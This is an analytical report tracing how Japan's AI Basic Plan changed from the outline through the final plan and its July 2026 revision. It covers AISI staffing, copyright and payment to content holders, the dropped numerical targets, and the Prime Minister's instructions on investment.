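The plan's structure barely changed after the consultation. The outline, the full draft and the final plan all have the same four chapters, three principles and four policies. The outline listed 59 measures, the Cabinet Office's full draft 62 and its final text 63. The review of regulations still appears twice. Of the four measures added since the outline, one comes from splitting a measure on AI chips and the next supercomputer in two. The other three are new: using AI for security in various fields, studying an economy in which AI agents trade with each other, and considering intellectual property rights in products and services made with AI.

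The Cabinet appears to have adopted, unchanged, the text that the Headquarters approved on 19 December. In slides from April 2026, the Cabinet Office's AI policy office quoted long passages of the adopted plan in Japanese, including those on AISI, data and content holders. These passages match the December text. The Cabinet Office's English translation doesn't match the Japanese exactly. The Japanese text lists copyright infringement among the risks of AI, while the translation has only "intellectual property". The translation also has local governments creating the conditions for adopting AI, whereas in the Japanese the national government creates them for local governments.

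### The edits the government had promised

All six edits that the government promised to commenters are in the full draft, though several do less than the commenters wanted.

Officials combined the two promised footnotes, on municipalities and on regional centres for AI research, into a single sentence. It mentions regional efforts to promote trials of AI, such as the AI Hokkaido Conference, and support centres for startups, such as STATION Ai. It includes no details of what any municipality did or how well it worked. After the full draft, officials added that ministries should spread good examples among local governments. The final plan still has no measure specifically for training municipal officials.

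The outline already included support for selling Japanese AI abroad and cooperating with other countries on open AI models. In the full draft, officials extended these ideas by adding "overseas expansion" to a measure on new business models and cooperation with other countries to a measure on training engineers and researchers. The draft still lacks the commitment to open, compatible data that the commenter on home-grown technology wanted.

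The edit on "leadership" changed the meaning a little more. In the outline, Japan would work with other countries to spread AI systems around the world, while in the full draft it builds and leads an international network. The full draft also omits the outline's phrase about a chance for Japan to "catch up", a deletion the government had not promised. Both the commenter behind the leadership edit and Yuko Harayama of the Expert Panel had objected to portraying Japan this way, so either could have prompted the deletion.

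Officials merged the outline's two measures on government use of AI and added a new one on buying AI properly and using it safely. They also added that procurement should depend on the kind of information involved and the purpose. The newspaper publishers' association had wanted the government to check how developers dealt with rights holders before buying their products, but no version of the plan requires this. Such a check could still appear elsewhere, as the Digital Agency was revising its May 2025 procurement guidelines and intended to consider the panel members' points on the subject, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the panel's 5 December meeting.

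The fuller wording on human capabilities is the most direct response to a comment. The outline left the term undefined, while the full draft lists creativity, thinking, judgment, adaptability and communication as the abilities the government wants people to improve. Officials also added liberal arts education to the measure on schooling.

Some other edits match comments, but the government did not credit them to anyone. The full draft adds deepfakes as an example of the misuse that the government will investigate under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act. Several commenters had asked for binding rules on deepfakes, but the draft contains none. Officials also promised to listen to the public when reviewing regulations. The full draft also answers the Japan Association of New Economy's question about peace-building by stating that people expect AI to contribute to it.

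Even without the comments, officials would have had to make choices like the last one when they turned notes into full sentences. They had also planned before the consultation to include more in the full text than in the outline. So a match between a comment and an uncredited edit is only weak evidence that the comment caused the edit.

### What officials added after the full draft

The more substantial changes came after the panel discussed the full draft on 5 December.

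| Subject | Outline | Full draft | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle | None | None | "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI" |
| AISI | Drastic strengthening | Drastic strengthening | About twice the staff at once, with the UK institute as benchmark |
| AI for government staff | Use throughout government | Routine use | Generative AI for ministry staff soon, with managers leading by example |
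| Shared data | Attention to data security | Attention to data security | Data security ensured, including against leaks of trade secrets |
| Risks to property | Property rights | Property rights | "Copyright and other property rights" |
| Follow-up | Headquarters checks progress | Headquarters checks progress | Benchmarks and monitoring added |

Officials made some of these changes within days. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) described a draft that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) discussed on 10 December. That draft already included the plan to double AISI's staff and the call for managers to use AI. It also included a warning that Japan's lag was becoming more conspicuous every year. This warning is in the final plan but not in the full draft.

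The new subtitle reflects a greater emphasis on "trustworthy AI", a term that appears once in the first chapter of the outline, twice in the full draft's and six times in the final plan's. The added passages present reliability as something Japan is known for and can reproduce in AI. The final plan also changes the full draft's call for society to try using AI into a call to use trustworthy AI. It has no test for deciding which systems qualify, so the new wording is little help to a company choosing between two models. The minutes of 5 December don't record anyone asking for this emphasis. Prime Minister Takaichi used the same slogan when the Headquarters approved the plan, but that doesn't show who came up with it.

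The passage on government staff has a more likely source in comments to the panel by Masaya Mori of Hakuhodo DY. He said that it would be useful to track how many ministry officials use generative AI, and that use by senior officials drives adoption by everyone else. The final plan calls for a system to encourage managers and top officials to use AI first. However, the Digital Agency was already planning to extend its AI platform, Gennai, to other ministries, so Mori's comments can explain the focus on managers better than they can explain the rollout.

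The change on protecting trade secrets is harder to trace. Nobody mentions them in the minutes, and the published replies to commenters contain no promise about them. The change has some practical effect, because officials building shared data platforms now have to ensure security, whereas earlier they only had to bear it in mind.

By contrast, any of several things could have led officials to name copyright among the risks. Commenters had raised it repeatedly, several panel members discussed it on 5 December, and the education ministry acknowledged the public's concern at the same meeting. The edit is small, since the earlier versions already covered property rights in general.

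### Doubling the staff of AISI

AISI had about 30 staff in December 2025, so doubling them would give it about 60. A footnote in the final plan says the UK's AI Security Institute had about 200 people or more in September 2025 and an initial budget of £100 million, or about ¥20 billion. The plan treats the doubling as an immediate step and the UK institute as a benchmark, but sets no date for matching it. Takaichi made that staffing level a goal with her instruction to aim for 200 people.

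The idea of doubling came up before the LDP put its own proposal in writing. At the panel meeting on 5 December, AISI's head, Akiko Murakami, said the institute had too few people and too little money compared with its foreign counterparts. She spoke of aiming to double both while making sure AISI could cope with such rapid growth. Naoto Ikegai repeated his call to use foreign institutes as a guide for AISI's staff and budget.

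On 19 December, the LDP's subcommittee on AI and web3 published *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025), an urgent proposal for strengthening AISI. The subcommittee also used the British institute as a benchmark and asked for an increase from 30 to 60 people. But the government's draft had included the doubling at least nine days earlier, so this proposal can't be its source. Party members may still have pushed for the doubling in private, or the government may have given them the figure, but the published record doesn't settle this.

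The LDP proposal is more specific than the plan about how to staff AISI. Every ministry would send staff, and AISI could pay experts more than civil servants earn. The Cabinet Office would share responsibility for the institute and help provide stable funding. The party also wanted AI developers around the world to ask AISI to evaluate their most advanced models before release. None of this is in the final plan, although Takaichi told ministers to gather people for AISI from all ministries, industry and universities.

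### The clause on payment to content holders

In the Cabinet Office's outline, the government promised transparency that would help protect and use property, including guidelines on paying content holders. The full draft kept the guidelines but changed "property" to "intellectual property" and added the industry ministry to those responsible for the measure.

The final plan no longer includes the guidelines. The government still promises transparency, and also promises to promote payment to content holders, set up a service to advise on infringement by generative AI, and provide clear information about AI and intellectual property.

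One change in this clause closely matches a request from the panel. On 5 December the lawyer Atsushi Okada said that the plan should treat transparency and payment side by side and avoid leaning too far towards payment. The earlier versions had oddly made guidelines on payment an example of how to achieve transparency. The final clause separates the two and puts transparency first.

But the minutes don't record Okada asking to remove the guidelines. At the same meeting, the Cabinet Office's intellectual property office said it was important to start with guidelines and win the public's understanding, and that its own study group was taking this approach. So the minutes help explain why the clause was reordered, but not why the promise of guidelines was dropped.

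The final version is a mixed result for newspaper publishers. The advice service could help a small publisher that suspects infringement and can't afford a lawyer. However, it is much harder to show that the government has failed to "promote" payment than it would have been to check whether it had issued guidelines on payment. Neither version gives publishers a right to be paid.

### The missing targets and the two sums of ¥1 trillion

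On 6 December Jiji Press reported on a draft of the plan that it had obtained the day before, when the panel met. According to Jiji, the draft aimed to raise public use of AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, and to attract about ¥1 trillion in private investment. Neither the published full draft nor the final plan contains any of these figures.

Jiji's source was probably another version of the full draft, or the draft together with a separate paper on targets. Jiji quoted the source's description of AI as an intellectual foundation and an execution platform, and the published full draft has the same phrase. In the panel's minutes, Miho Naganuma of NEC called it a step forward to set numerical targets in the plan, which suggests that members had also seen proposed figures. Still, no published document has been identified as the source of the targets.

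Most members who discussed targets that day were cautious. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, who had earlier asked for an investment figure, now said that numbers without a proper basis would damage trust in the policy and that the government needn't force them into this plan. He suggested comparing Japan with Britain, Germany, France and South Korea, because the United States and China were too far ahead. Ren Ito of Sakana AI preferred to measure whether AI had changed how organisations work. Yutaka Matsuo, the chair, thought targets were important but shouldn't be rushed. The government concluded that it was too early to set targets, according to Asia News Network.

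As a compromise, the final plan promises to set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor progress. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, had given similar advice, but he also wanted a specialist organisation inside the government to do the monitoring and act as a think tank. Murakami argued against creating new organisations while skilled people were scarce. The plan leaves the monitoring with the Headquarters and doesn't specify what it will measure.

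On 19 December, Takaichi said the government would invest more than ¥1 trillion in AI-related measures "for the time being", according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. This is public money, whereas Jiji's target was for private investment. She gave no period for the spending, so it can't be converted into an annual amount. She also promised to introduce tax incentives for investment and strengthen those for research, and asked ministers to use these commitments to persuade companies to invest.

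Her other instructions also went beyond the plan. More than 100,000 government employees were to have access to Gennai from May 2026. The industry minister was to work with companies on a Japanese foundation model for robots and other physical AI. Ministers were to use over ¥400 billion already set aside in an economic package to develop AI services for social problems. They were also to bring an international AI summit to Japan as soon as possible. The LDP also called for an early summit in its proposal of the same day. The seventh instruction was the request for a fuller plan by the summer.

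### What the July 2026 revision kept and dropped

The revised plan puts much more weight on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct themselves. It also focuses on "vertical AI", built for a particular industry, and on physical AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026), the government reports that 180,000 of its employees now have access to Gennai, well above Takaichi's figure. It also commits to an early AI summit in Japan and to reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

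The revised plan gives AISI more tasks but no staffing figure. It drops the promise to double the staff and the comparison with Britain, and makes only a general promise to recruit more people with technical expertise. AISI is to evaluate advanced models for threats to national security, write safety guidelines for agentic AI, and collect information on incidents and weaknesses in AI systems. The government also wants a way for AISI's evaluations to influence rules and the work of ministries, which the first plan left vague.

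The revised plan gives AISI a longer list of tasks but no staffing figure, which makes it harder to judge whether the institute will have enough people for the new work. Earlier in 2026, members of a working group on AISI had already questioned how much it could do with its existing staff. One doubted that it could spare anyone to explain AI risks to the public, and another pointed out that companies could lure trained specialists away with higher pay.

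The revised plan doesn't contain the 50% and 80% targets either. It repeats the promise of benchmarks and monitoring in almost the same words but still doesn't name a benchmark. This is despite an admission that Japan's gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025.

A footnote in the revised plan gives investment projections for fiscal year 2040. The English translation is garbled, but it seems to give ¥23.1 trillion for vertical AI, ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI and ¥68 trillion for semiconductors. These sums combine public and private money, so they can't be compared directly with either of the ¥1 trillion figures from December. The footnote also projects that faster adoption of AI will add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. Takaichi had asked for investment targets, but these figures are forecasts from a joint meeting of two government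 councils in June. The footnote doesn't divide the investment between the government and companies, so neither can be held to a specific amount.

The clause on content holders is almost unchanged. The government again promises to promote payment, offer advice and provide information, and it has not restored the guidelines on payment. But the final plan adds a measure to protect people whose voices AI copies without permission. The government promises guidelines on how existing civil law protects them and a study of whether to change the law, including the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.
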